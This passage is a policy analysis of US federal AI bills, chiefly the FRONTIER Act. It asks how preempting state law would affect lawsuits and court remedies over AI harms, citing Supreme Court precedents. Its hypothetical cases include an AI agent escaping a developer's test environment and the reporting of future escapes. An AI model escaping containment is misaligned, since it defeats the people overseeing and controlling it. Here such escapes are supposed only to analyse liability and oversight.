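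*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz are discussing with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If injured people could rely on that duty in court, the draft would widen this route considerably. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty and the draft broadly preempted state law, it could narrow the route considerably. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms. No such law had passed by early December.

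### Would sparing child-safety laws leave larger risks uncovered?

Congress could protect lawsuits over harm to children while stopping states from addressing catastrophic risk. A bill that overrode state AI laws but exempted only those on child safety would make that outcome more likely, because judges often take one named exception to mean that legislators intended no others. Maya's parents could continue suing Northlight, but the company would argue that Congress had barred a claim over an escaped AI agent.

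The FRONTIER Act is safer for these lawsuits because it also spares "generally applicable laws". Negligence, public nuisance and consumer-protection laws apply to every business, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress doesn't intend to displace states' traditional powers. In 2009 the Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug maker over its warnings, even though federal regulators had approved them.

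However, a judge's power to order remedies is less secure. Suppose a state wins one case over Pip and another over an agent that escaped from Northlight's test environment. The judge could safely appoint an auditor to check Pip's age limits, because the Act preserves requirements that protect minors. If she also ordered the auditor to inspect the test environment, or Northlight to report future escapes to the state, Northlight could object that the Act reserves those subjects for the federal government. The Act preserves general laws and orders only if they "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and an injunction against Northlight arguably does. An order only to isolate the agents would be easier to defend, since the Act's list of reserved subjects doesn't include containment.

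A clause that preserves ordinary lawsuits doesn't always protect them. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a driver's claim that her 1987 Honda should have had an airbag. Federal law preserved common-law claims, but regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Court held that a verdict for her would have conflicted with that decision. A developer whose licensed auditor had approved its safeguards could make the same argument against a verdict that found them inadequate.

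In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that the Act's wording might lead courts to apply its preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. He also objects that the preemption would take effect immediately, while the new auditing market would take years to develop. Public Knowledge, which opposed the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

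There is a good argument for accepting some federal preemption of state laws. Federal auditors could inspect every large developer before a disaster, whereas a state has to find a legal violation and then win a case against one company. If the federal system worked, it would be worth losing a few state reporting rules. Child-safety groups might also get a bill through Congress that people worried about catastrophic risk could never pass alone.

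The public may lose interest in the rest of the bill once legislators have protected children. An exemption for minors is easy to explain, but few voters will notice whether a judge can order an inspection of a test environment. The clause preserving general laws therefore matters more for catastrophic risk than the exemption for minors. Congress could remove much of the doubt about that clause by stating that it also protects court orders and settlements made under those laws.
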